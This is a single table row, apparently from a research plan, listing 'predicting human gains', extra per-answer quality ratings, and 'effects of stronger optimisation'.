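| Predicting human gains | One extra rating per answer for each quality, if single ratings exist | Effects of stronger optimisation |
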